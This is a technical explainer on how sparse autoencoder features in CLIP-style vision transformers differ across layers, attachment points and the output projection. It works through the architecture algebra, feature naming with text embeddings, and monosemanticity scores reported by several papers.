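# How sparse autoencoder features differ across the layers and attachment points of a vision transformer

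## Vision transformers, sparse autoencoders and where the two can be joined

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into squares, turns each square into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. These vectors are the network's activations, and a single number in a vector rarely corresponds to anything a person would name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much simpler network, trained afterwards to rewrite an activation vector as a short list of active features from a dictionary of hundreds or thousands. Many of these features are easy to interpret, such as one that responds to parrots and another that responds to pencils.

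An SAE is trained on activations from a particular place in the network. A vision transformer has dozens of such places, and SAEs trained at different places learn different sets of features. How the network processes an image determines what the activation vector at each place can contain.

### One image through CLIP ViT-L/14

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) presented CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. CLIP's image network comes in several versions, and the largest vision transformer among them is ViT-L/14, where "L" stands for large and 14 is the width in pixels of each square patch of the input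 image.

The model cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 patches of 588 numbers each (14 × 14 pixels × 3 colour channels). A learned matrix maps each patch to a vector of 1,024 numbers, called the patch token. The model places one more vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. This token starts out the same for every image. The model then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 257 vectors, because without it the later layers would have no information about where each patch was in the picture. CLIP also normalises the vectors once before the first block, which is a small change from the original design.

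Then come 24 blocks. Writing $z_0$ for the 257 vectors at the start, block $\ell$ computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell .$$

LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned gain and offset. MSA is multi-head self-attention. In each of 16 heads, every token computes weights over all 257 tokens and receives a weighted average of vectors derived from them. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Patch tokens therefore get information about the rest of the picture only through attention, and the class token gets all its information about the picture the same way.

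The plus signs matter most for SAEs. Attention and the MLP each take a normalised copy of a token's vector as input and add their output to the original instead of overwriting it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After 24 blocks, it is the token's starting vector plus 48 additions, half from attention and half from MLPs, and its width stays at 1,024 numbers throughout.

At the end CLIP discards the patch tokens. It takes the final state of the class token, $z_{24}^0$, normalises it and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$:

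$$y = \mathrm{LN}(z_{24}^0), \qquad e = W y .$$

The post-projection output $e$ is a vector of 768 numbers, in the same space as the outputs of CLIP's text network. To compare an image with a caption, CLIP scales their vectors to unit length and takes the dot product.

OpenAI also trained a version of ViT-L/14 at 336 by 336 pixels. It has the same blocks and widths but 576 patches, hence 577 tokens.

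### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Researchers often treat each of the stream's 1,024 coordinates as a neuron. The obvious way to interpret a neuron is to collect the images on which its value is largest, but these images usually show a mix of unrelated things. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of neurons that fire for both cellphones and rulers.

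A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, in which the network represents each concept as a direction, a combination of many neurons, and has more of these directions than neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's values for the three concepts are then 1, −½ and −½, and the second's are 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so neither neuron stands for one concept. Three detectors, one aligned with each direction, can still identify the concept if they set negative readings to zero. When only the first concept is present, their readings are 1, −½ and −½, so only the first detector has a nonzero output.

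If two of the three concepts are present, their detectors still turn on at half strength, but if all three are present, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. The packing works only if few concepts occur together, which is why the search for the hidden directions relies heavily on sparsity. An SAE will return a dictionary whether or not a real vision transformer stores everything it computes in this form, which is still an open question.

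### What an SAE computes

An SAE is roughly the bank of detectors from the toy case, with the directions learned from data. Let $v$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers and let the SAE have $\omega$ features. In the notation of Pach and colleagues,

$$\phi(v) = \sigma\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\top (v - b)\right), \qquad \hat v = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^\top \phi(v) + b .$$

The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines how strongly each feature activates, the function $\sigma$ sets most of these activations to zero, and the decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rebuilds the input as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature. The vector $b$ is a learned offset, and the ratio $\omega / d$ is the expansion factor.

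Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \lVert v - \hat v \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \phi(v) \rVert_1 .$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Training uses no labels, so a person or a scoring method has to work out afterwards what, if anything, a feature means. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, also hold every decoder direction to unit length. Without a constraint like this, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the SAE's activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate.

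Four variants recur in the vision literature.

- A ReLU SAE, often called "vanilla", sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty above for sparsity. The number of active features can vary freely from one input to the next.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations for each input and zeroes the rest, which fixes the sparsity directly.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so that $K$ is an average and a complicated image can take more features than a plain one.
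- A Matryoshka SAE changes the reconstruction target. It orders the features into nested groups and requires each group, from the smallest up, to rebuild the input by itself. Pach and colleagues let the groups end at 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the features. The scheme combines with any of the other three.

A smaller $K$ makes an SAE's reconstruction less accurate. In an appendix to the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, a Matryoshka SAE with one active feature per image captures 31.3% of the variance in the activations, and one with 50 captures 74.9%. BatchTopK SAEs limit the number of active features across a batch during training, but afterwards they use a learned threshold for each feature so that they can process single images. With $K$ set to 20, the measured average ranged from 19.2 to 25.1 active features, depending on the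 layer and the width. Two SAEs with the same nominal $K$ can therefore differ slightly in sparsity.

### The attachment points

An SAE can take any vector in the forward pass as input. In practice, researchers use a few kinds of vector, and not every model has all of them.

| Attachment point | What the SAE reconstructs | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a block, patch tokens | $z_\ell^i$ for $i \geq 1$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
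| Residual stream after a block, class token | $z_\ell^0$ | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Attention output | $\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| MLP output | $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Output in a space shared with text | $Wy$ in CLIP | yes | yes, from a pooling head | no | no |

The residual stream is by far the most common place to attach an SAE. An SAE there receives the accumulated output of all the blocks so far, while an SAE on an attention or MLP output receives only what that component adds at one layer.

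The class-token row has a gap because SigLIP, a CLIP-like model from Google, has no class token to follow from layer to layer. As *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) explains, CLIP's class token gathers information through all the layers, whereas SigLIP uses a separate learned query that gathers it from the patch tokens in one extra attention layer after the last block. The resulting pooled vector has 768, 1,024 or 1,152 numbers in the three model sizes that *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) lists, and SigLIP compares it with text much as CLIP compares its projected class token. *SigLIP 2* (2025) also distinguishes the image encoder's un-pooled output from the pooling head's output, and attaches a caption-writing decoder to the un-pooled one.

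DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without captions, produces a class token and patch tokens, but neither is aligned with text. In the supervised ViT of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a classifier converts the normalised class token into scores for a fixed list of categories. An SAE can be attached to the final class token in both models, but only CLIP-style models have a point where feature directions and text embeddings share the same space.

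Pach and colleagues use "last layer" for different activations depending on the encoder. For CLIP, it means the class token after the projection. For encoders without a class token, such as SigLIP, they train on two random tokens per image from the final layer. Comparing the "last layer" of CLIP with that of SigLIP therefore means comparing a summary of the whole image with individual patches.

Token type also changes how many training vectors an SAE gets from each image. A class-token SAE gets one. Pach and colleagues train for 100,000 steps on batches of 4,096 vectors, about 410 million in all. Their images come from ImageNet, which has roughly 1.3 million, so their class-token SAEs pass over the same vectors more than 300 times. An SAE trained on all tokens of ViT-L/14 gets 257 vectors per image and can reach a similar total in far fewer passes. But vectors from the same image overlap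 in content, so 257 of them provide less varied data than vectors from 257 separate images.

The attachment point also affects the size of an SAE's dictionary, even when the expansion factor is fixed. At an expansion factor of 64, an SAE on the residual stream of ViT-L/14 has 65,536 features, while one on the post-projection output has 49,152 because the projected vector is shorter.

### Reading a layer number

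"Layer 23" refers to different blocks in different papers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues number the blocks from 1 and use 0 for the embedded image before any block, while much software numbers the blocks from 0. Code libraries also commonly provide a list of states whose entry 0 is the embedding, which matches Dosovitskiy and colleagues' numbering. In a 24-block model, layer 23 is the second-to-last block if the blocks are numbered from 1 and the last block if they are numbered from 0.

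| State of the residual stream | Blocks from 1, embedding as 0 | Blocks from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first block | 0 | no number |
| After 1 block | 1 | 0 |
| After 12 blocks | 12 | 11 |
| After 23 blocks | 23 | 22 |
| After all 24 blocks | 24 | 23 |

The quickest way to tell how a paper numbers its layers is to compare the model's block count with the lowest and highest layer numbers in the paper. Joseph and colleagues number the 12 blocks of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 0 to 11, so layer 11 is the last block. *Part 1 Enhancing Inner Alignment in CLIP Vision Transformers* refers to "layers 22, 23, and 24". In a 24-block model, layer 24 exists only if the count starts at 1 or treats the embedding as layer 0.

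It is unclear whether Pach and colleagues number layers from 0 or 1. They attach SAEs after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 of the 24-block ViT-L/14. They probably count from 0, because layers 11, 17 and 23 would then fall after 12, 18 and 24 blocks. Those points are half way, three quarters of the way and the end of the model, and the spacing looks deliberate. However, they define $f_l$ as the first $l$ layers of the model, which, read literally, puts layer 23 one block short of the end. The difference hardly matters at layer 11 but matters more at layer 23, where it determines whether the SAE receives the residual stream from before or after the final block.

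Layer labels can also be confusing because some tools let the user attach a sparse autoencoder to a block's input as well as its output. If blocks are numbered from 0, the input to block 22 is the same as the output of block 21, and both are the state after 22 blocks. It is safest to convert every label to "after $n$ blocks" before comparing two papers.

### From one layer to whole suites

SAEs became popular on language models first, and early work on vision transformers attached them at single points. In April 2024 Hugo Fry published an SAE trained on ImageNet images, using the class token's residual stream activations at one late layer of CLIP's large ViT. Fry chose the class token to get features relevant to the whole image, and a late layer to get abstract ones. About 26 features were active on an average image, and the reconstruction captured 86% of the variance. Some features were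 very abstract, such as one for the First World War era, but most of the dictionary's features fired rarely and with no visible pattern. In the same year Sukrut Rao and colleagues used CLIP's embeddings to name SAE features automatically.

One SAE at one layer cannot show how features change with depth, and Fry had named patch tokens and the remaining layers as the next step. *A suite of vision sparse autoencoders* took that step for a version of ViT-L/14 trained on the public LAION-2B image collection. Each of its TopK SAEs has 65,536 features, 32 of them active at a time, and was trained on all 257 tokens of 4.5 million images. (The post gives the expansion factor as 16, but 65,536 divided by the stream's width of 1,024 is 64.) Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, built PatchSAE, which locates concepts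 in specific image patches. Joseph and colleagues then trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on the residual stream of every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, and Pach and colleagues covered four layers and the projection of ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels.

Each of the three multi-layer collections decomposes a different CLIP image encoder. The collections also differ in SAE variant, training images and choice of tokens. Differences between layers are therefore much easier to interpret within one collection than across collections.

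## What the architecture implies for each attachment point

Some differences between SAE dictionaries follow from the equations of the forward pass. The equations determine what information is present at each attachment point and by which routes it can reach CLIP's output, so claims about these can be proved for any trained weights. Which features an SAE learns also depends on the images and on the SAE's own training, so claims about learned features are expectations until an experiment confirms them.

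### Residual stream and block outputs

Let $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ be the vectors that the attention and the MLP of block $\ell$ add to the class token. After $n$ blocks its state is

$$z_n^0 = z_0^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

and the same holds for every patch token. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) used this sum to trace CLIP's output back to individual layers. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) splits it further for ViT-L/14: each attention output is itself a sum over 16 heads, which makes 384 head contributions in 24 layers.

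Suppose block 5 adds a direction that represents stripes to a token's vector. If block 9 adds the same direction, an SAE on the residual stream cannot separate the two additions. If block 9 subtracts it instead, the two contributions may cancel, leaving no stripe direction in the vector.

Unless a later block cancels them, the stripes from block 5 stay in the stream and reach a residual-stream SAE after block 12, but block 12's own output lacks them unless it adds them again. A feature on a block's output can also represent something the block removes. If block 9 cancels the stripes, its output contains the reversed stripe direction, so the top images for that feature would show stripes even though the block is removing them. To tell whether a block is adding or removing stripes, one has to compare the feature's decoder direction with what was already in the stream, as top images alone are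 not enough.

An SAE trained on the residual stream can miss small contributions to it. If the 48 additions in ViT-L/14 were uncorrelated and varied equally across images, each would account for about 2% of the variance in the class token's final state. An SAE that captured 90% of that variance could then omit four additions completely, whereas an SAE trained on one of those four outputs would have only that output to reconstruct. Real contributions are neither equal nor uncorrelated, so the amount a residual-stream SAE misses has to be measured.

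Neighbouring residual-stream points differ by one attention output and one MLP output, so their dictionaries should overlap heavily where those additions are small compared with the stream. The outputs of two neighbouring MLPs have no terms in common, so this argument does not apply to their dictionaries.

Before the first block, the class token is identical for every image, so an SAE trained on it would have only one constant vector to reconstruct. Each attention layer can then add information about the image to the class token. The full set of 257 tokens can't gain information this way, because each block computes its output only from the full set before it. Later blocks can change the form of that information but not add to it. For example, the pixels of a dog photograph already determine that it shows a dog, but an SAE's encoder can only detect "dog" once something close to a single direction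 represents it. The layer at which this happens for a given concept has to be found by experiment.

### From the last residual state to the projected output

Write $x$ for the class token's final state, $z_{24}^0$. Spelled out, CLIP's last step is

$$e = W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{s} + \beta\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the 1,024 coordinates of $x$, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned gain and offset, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are both linear, so they combine with $W$ into one matrix $M$ with 768 rows and 1,024 columns:

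$$e = \frac{1}{s(x)}\,M x + W\beta, \qquad M = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{1024}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right).$$

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) likewise folds the gain and offset of CLIP's normalisation into the adjacent matrices. The division by $s$ has to stay outside, because $s$ differs from image to image. (The formula in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* leaves out the final normalisation, so it is a simplification.)

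An SAE on the final residual state writes $x = b + \sum_j f_j d_j + r$, where $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $d_j$ its decoder direction and $r$ the reconstruction error. Substituting gives

$$e = \frac{1}{s(x)}\Big(M b + \sum_j f_j\,M d_j + M r\Big) + W\beta .$$

A residual-stream feature with direction $d_j$ therefore maps to $M d_j$ in the output space. This direction is the same for every image, and only the size of the feature's contribution varies.

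The matrix $M$ maps 1,024 dimensions to 768, so it sends at least 256 independent directions to zero. One of them is always the vector with all coordinates equal, because the normalisation subtracts the mean. CLIP's ViT-B models map 768 dimensions to 512, so they also send at least 256 independent directions to zero.

The directions that $M$ sends to zero can still have a small effect on the output. Moving $x$ along one of them leaves $Mx$ unchanged but generally changes $s$, which rescales $Mx$ relative to the constant $W\beta$. CLIP scales $e$ to unit length before comparing it with text, which would cancel the rescaling if not for $W\beta$. The remaining effect is to tilt $e$ towards or away from $W\beta$, whatever the direction represented in the residual stream.

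Losing 256 directions also doesn't mean losing 256 features, because a feature disappears only if its decoder direction $d_j$ lies entirely in the lost subspace. A random direction would have on average a quarter of its squared length there, but learned directions are not random. CLIP's training favours putting information that helps to match captions in the directions that $M$ preserves, though the blocks may use the remaining directions for intermediate results. Anyone with the weights can check how much of each feature remains by computing the length of $M d_j$.

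A toy example, which ignores normalisation, shows how the projection can merge two features. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is active on photographs of dogs and (0.6, 0, −0.8) on drawings of dogs. Their cosine similarity is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so an SAE can easily tell them apart. If the projection drops the third coordinate, both become (0.6, 0). An SAE on the output can still learn a dog feature, but it can no longer separate photographs from drawings unless some other direction preserves the distinction.

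A projection can also separate directions that were nearly parallel. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, and an SAE that represents both by (1, 0) makes an error of only 1% of the squared length. If the projection shrinks the first coordinate to a tenth, they become (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), which are perpendicular, and representing both by (0.1, 0) gives an error of 50%. A matrix can't turn one direction into two, but for an SAE with a limited number of active features, separating this pair reduces the error much more after the projection than before it.

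Algebraically, the projection can merge features or separate them, so determining which side of it has the more interpretable dictionary requires measured scores.

Dividing by $s$ can change which images rank highest for a feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on an image with $s = 2$ and 8 on an image with $s = 1$. The first image ranks higher in the residual stream, but the feature contributes 5 units to the first image's output and 8 to the second's. Someone who interprets features from their top images could therefore see a different set on each side of the projection, even if the projection preserves the feature's direction.

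### Naming features with text

The projection does, however, make it possible to name features. The decoder directions of an SAE on $e$ lie in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so one can compare each direction with the embedding of any word.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, did this for three CLIP image encoders. They trained SAEs on the encoders' pooled outputs for CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text network. Each feature received the word whose embedding was closest to its decoder direction:

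$$\mathrm{name}(j) = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(d_j, T(v)\big),$$

where $T(v)$ is the text embedding of the word $v$. (The paper prints "arg min", but its text describes the highest similarity.) The idea is that if feature $j$ alone is active, the SAE outputs a multiple of $d_j$, so $d_j$ should resemble the embedding of an image that contains that concept and nothing else. Some of the names fit their images well. The top images for "asleep", for example, showed sleeping animals of several species.

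To test the names, Rao and colleagues surveyed 22 people about 15 of one SAE's 8,192 features, five each with high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned words. For each feature, respondents saw 12 top images and rated whether the images shared a theme and whether the word described it. Ratings for a shared theme fell with similarity, and SAE features scored higher than nine individual neurons. The sample is tiny. The encoder was also CLIP's ResNet-50, a convolutional network, so the result is only indirect evidence about vision transformers.

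Rao and colleagues found that the names of features in the same encoder also predicted their effects on a classifier, at least for the ten features they tested. They trained the classifier to separate landbirds from waterbirds, using images in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. It used five SAE features per class, which they sorted by name into bird features, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and others, such as "forest" and "beach". Keeping only the bird features raised accuracy on a test set with mixed backgrounds from 82.8% to 89.4%, and removing only the bird features lowered it to 60.8%.

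The named features predict image attributes less accurately than a direct comparison with text. On SUNAttributes, where people have labelled photographs with 102 attributes, the named features reached a Jaccard index of 18.3, while comparing CLIP's image embeddings directly with the attribute words gave 22.0. The Jaccard index is the overlap between predicted and true attributes as a share of their union. On ViT-L/14, a classifier built on the features reached 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet, against 83.9% for one built on CLIP's raw outputs. This shows that the SAE preserved the information, but not that the names are correct, because the classifier's accuracy does not depend on them.

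The vocabulary also limits how accurate a feature's name can be. Two features in the study were given the same word for bridges as their name, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave each feature the correct name. When the researchers instead removed the shared word, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively.

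The method assigns a word to every feature, however poor the best match. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) therefore added three conditions in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. The cosine similarity has to exceed 0.42, the best word has to score more than twice as high as the runner-up, and only the best match counts where several variants of a word compete. They applied these conditions to SAEs on the projected output of ViT-L/14. Their Matryoshka SAE nests levels of sparsity, whereas the one that Pach and colleagues used nests parts of the dictionary. The same features have to reconstruct the input with 64 of them active, then with more, up to all 6,144. The version in the table gives extra weight to the sparser levels.

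| SAE with 6,144 features | Cosine above 0.42 | Ratio above 2 | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda$ = 0.001 | 351 | 169 | 8 |
| ReLU, $\lambda$ = 0.03 | 3,308 | 380 | 97 |
| TopK, $K$ = 64 | 3,797 | 1,322 | 238 |
| TopK, $K$ = 256 | 943 | 1,579 | 134 |
| Matryoshka | 1,136 | 1,429 | 140 |

Even in the best SAE, fewer than 4% of features pass. Wider dictionaries do not help. With 24,576 features, the TopK SAE with $K$ = 64 again has 238 passing features, and the Matryoshka SAE has 121. But these counts are a poor measure of how many features are meaningful. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a meaningful feature for blue can fail the ratio condition because its runner-up is the same word in German.

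The threshold of 0.42 also has no absolute meaning. The SAE's learned offset $b$ is not part of any decoder direction, so it is natural to subtract it from the text embeddings before comparing them with those directions. When Zaigrajew and colleagues did this, the highest similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.2, whereas good matches scored above 0.42 without the subtraction. More than 95% of concepts had the same best feature either way, which suggests that the ranking of features is much more trustworthy than the similarity score.

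A decoder direction that lies close to a word's embedding is good evidence for a feature's name, but the feature's top images are worth checking as well. CLIP's training only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, so image vectors and text vectors can occupy different regions of the shared space. Zaigrajew and colleagues subtract a separate mean from each kind of vector before training their SAEs. One of their image-trained Matryoshka SAEs then left 0.7% of the variance unexplained on images and 6.0% on captions, so the two kinds of vector have much in common. However, *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Papadimitriou and colleagues that most features of SAEs trained on the shared space were active only for images or only for text.

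### Text names at earlier layers

A residual-stream direction in ViT-L/14 has 1,024 coordinates and a text embedding has 768, so their cosine similarity is undefined until the direction is mapped to $M d_j$. This mapping is well founded for an SAE on the class token after all 24 blocks, because $M d_j$ is exactly what the feature contributes to the output, up to the factor $1/s$. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* uses a linear projection, whereas some earlier contrastive methods used a non-linear one. With a non-linear projection, no fixed output direction would correspond to a feature.

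At earlier points $M d_j$ tells only part of the story. If one changes the class token by $\varepsilon d_j$ after $n$ blocks, its final state changes by

$$\Delta x = \varepsilon d_j + \sum_{k=n+1}^{24}\left(\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k\right).$$

The first term passes straight through the residual stream. The others arise because the later blocks take the altered token as input and produce different outputs. There are two such terms after 23 blocks and 24 after 12 blocks, and they depend on the image, since neither attention nor the MLP is linear. The same feature can thus push the output in one direction for one picture and in another for the next.

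We can prove that these indirect terms exist, but not how large they are. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* found that the last few attention layers account for most of the direct effects on CLIP's output. Early layers therefore seem to affect the output mainly through later layers, and $M d_j$ would miss most of that effect. An early direction may still pass through the remaining blocks nearly unchanged, in which case its text name could be right. Such names probably become less reliable the further the SAE is from the output, and a fair test would compare them with the features' top images at each layer.

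Patch-token features have no direct term because CLIP never applies $M$ to a patch token. They can influence the output only through attention into the class token. Joseph and colleagues capture both the direct and indirect routes at every layer by setting a feature's value by hand and recording which words become more probable at CLIP's output.

### What the contrastive loss acts on

A user can apply the final normalisation and $W$ to each patch token and compare the results with text, for instance to find the part of a picture that matches a word, but CLIP's training never made this comparison. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, each training step takes 32,768 image-text pairs and computes one unit-length vector per image and one per caption. The loss is a cross-entropy over all the pairwise cosine similarities, and it is lower when each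 true pair scores high relative to the false ones. For a vision transformer, the image's vector is the projected class token, so the loss doesn't use projected patch tokens.

Projected patch tokens may still match text to some degree, because they pass through the same weights as the class token and the class token draws its content from them. But this match would be a side effect, and experiments would have to show whether it is strong enough to use for naming an SAE's features.

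The final block widens the gap. Its attention uses the patch tokens from after block 23, and the model never uses what the final block adds to them. Training therefore adjusts the last MLP only for its effect on class tokens, although the model runs it on all 257 tokens. Setting a feature by hand on the patch tokens after all 24 blocks does not change $e$, whereas the same intervention one block earlier can. Whether an intervention on patch tokens at "layer 23" can have any effect may therefore depend on how a paper numbers its blocks. SigLIP differs because its loss also shapes the final patch tokens through the pooling head.

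## Automatic scores compared across layers and the projection

Researchers have to examine every feature to find out which side of the projection has the more interpretable dictionary, or which layer has the features that are easiest to understand, because algebra alone is not enough. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers mostly use scores that a program can compute.

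*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* compares the monosemanticity scores of features at five attachment points in CLIP ViT-L/14: the class token after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and the post-projection output. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs at each point with $K$ set to 20 and expansion factors from 1 to 64. A feature's score is high if the images that activate it resemble one another.

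### How the monosemanticity score works

The calculation for one feature has four steps.

1. A separate image encoder turns each of $N$ images into a vector. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine between their vectors.
2. The feature's activations on the $N$ images are rescaled so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Call the rescaled activation on image $n$ $\tilde a_n$.
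3. Each pair of images gets a weight $r_{nm} = \tilde a_n \tilde a_m$, which is large only if both images activate the feature strongly.
4. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} r_{nm}\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} r_{nm}} .$$

Suppose a feature has activations of 10 and 8 on two photographs of parrots, 5 on a bowl of fruit and 0 on a ruler. The rescaled activations are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. With invented similarities, the pairs contribute as follows.

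| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1 and parrot 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Parrot 1 and fruit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Parrot 2 and fruit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Any pair with the ruler | 0 | any | 0 |

The products add up to 0.95 and the weights to 1.7, so the score is 0.56. If the fruit did not activate the feature, only the first pair would count and the score would be 0.9.

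The formula printed in the preprint instead ends by dividing by the number of pairs, which is six here, and would give 0.16. This would lower a feature's score simply because the feature is rare. If we add 96 images that do not activate the feature, the weighted average stays at 0.56, while the preprint's version drops to about 0.0002.

The published scores almost certainly come from the weighted average. Under the preprint's formula, a feature could score 1.00 only if every image activated it fully and all had the same embedding. Several features score 1.00 on a varied set of photographs, which rules out that formula. The best-feature scores are also the same in the preprint and the final version, so the final version seems to correct the formula without changing the computation.

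The score's baseline depends on the image encoder. Pach and colleagues use DINOv2 ViT-B for their main results and CLIP ViT-B for some of the appendices. With DINOv2, the raw neurons of the class token average 0.0135 at all five attachment points, and with CLIP ViT-B they average about 0.48, with hardly any spread in either case. A raw neuron has a nonzero value on nearly every image, so nearly every pair of images gets some weight and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. A score of 0.5 is therefore very good with DINOv2 but close to random with CLIP ViT-B.

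A neuron with 16 nearly identical top images can still score at the baseline, because thousands of moderately activating images outweigh them. Part of the large gap in scores between neurons and SAE features therefore reflects how often they are active. This effect is smaller between two SAEs, but it remains if one has features that fire more often.

### Agreement with human judgement

Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgements collected on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of 1,000 questions showed the top images for two features and asked which set had images that were more similar to each other and more focused on one thing. The study had 71 participants, with three answering each question and the majority answer used.

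In the final version, the majority picked the higher-scoring feature in 82.8% of cases (79.0% in the preprint). Agreement was 56.6%, barely better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

The overall figure of 82.8% assumes that all differences in score between 0 and 0.9 are equally common, which isn't true of a real dictionary. In the BatchTopK SAE after layer 22 with an expansion factor of 4, for example, the scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Two features picked at random would typically differ by 0.2 or less, so people would agree with the score less often than the overall figure suggests.

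All the features in the study came from the last layers of the models. The study is good evidence that large differences in score between such features are visible to people. It does not test whether the score works equally well at layer 11, where features may respond to different kinds of things.

### Best features

The main results give the score of the single best feature in each SAE. For BatchTopK SAEs with an expansion factor of 16, the best scores with DINOv2 are 0.90, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.93 after the four layers and 0.85 after the projection. Because each score comes from one feature out of more than 10,000, the lower score after the projection is weak evidence that features there score lower overall.

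The Matryoshka SAEs of the same width give a different order: 0.89, 0.96, 1.00 and 0.96 after the four layers, and 0.91 after the projection. Layer 11 now has the lowest score. Its best score also changes erratically with the expansion factor, from 1.00 at 8 to 0.89 at 16 and back to 1.00 at 64. At an expansion factor of 64, both types of SAE reach 1.00 at every point, so the best scores can no longer be used to rank the points or the SAE types.

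A wide dictionary could produce a perfect score through a feature that activates on only two images in the evaluation set. Only that pair has any weight, so its similarity is the feature's score, and two nearly identical photographs would give a score close to 1. Wider dictionaries contain more rare features, so one of them is more likely to activate on such a pair.

Best scores also vary little between models. For Matryoshka SAEs with an expansion factor of 4, they range from 0.87 to 0.95 across the five points in CLIP, and from 0.85 to 0.92 across the last layers of CLIP, SigLIP and two other image encoders. I expect a statistic that separates attachment points well to vary more than this.

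### Average features

The averages over all features are more informative. The preprint's appendices list them for both image encoders, along with the variance explained. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an expansion factor of 16.

| Attachment point | Features | Average score, DINOv2 | Average score, CLIP ViT-B | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 11 | 16,384 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 74.7% |
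| After layer 17 | 16,384 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 72.9% |
| After layer 22 | 16,384 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 76.8% |
| After layer 23 | 16,384 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 76.0% |
| Post-projection output | 12,288 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 78.6% |

The average rises steeply between layers 11 and 22, mostly after layer 17. Layers 22 and 23 are almost equal, and the post-projection output is slightly lower. An expansion factor of 4 gives the same pattern. For layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 and the post-projection output, the averages are 0.04, 0.08, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19 under DINOv2 and 0.53, 0.57, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.61 under CLIP ViT-B.

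The best feature after layer 11 scores 0.90, while the average is 0.03. So a few features there respond to very similar images, but most respond to images hardly more alike than random ones, at least as DINOv2 represents them.

The layers rank in the same order under both image encoders, but the size of the improvement differs. At an expansion factor of 4, the average score after layer 22 is about seven times as far above the baseline as the average after layer 11 under DINOv2, but only about three times as far under CLIP ViT-B. It is therefore safer to say that late features score higher than to say how many times more monosemantic they are.

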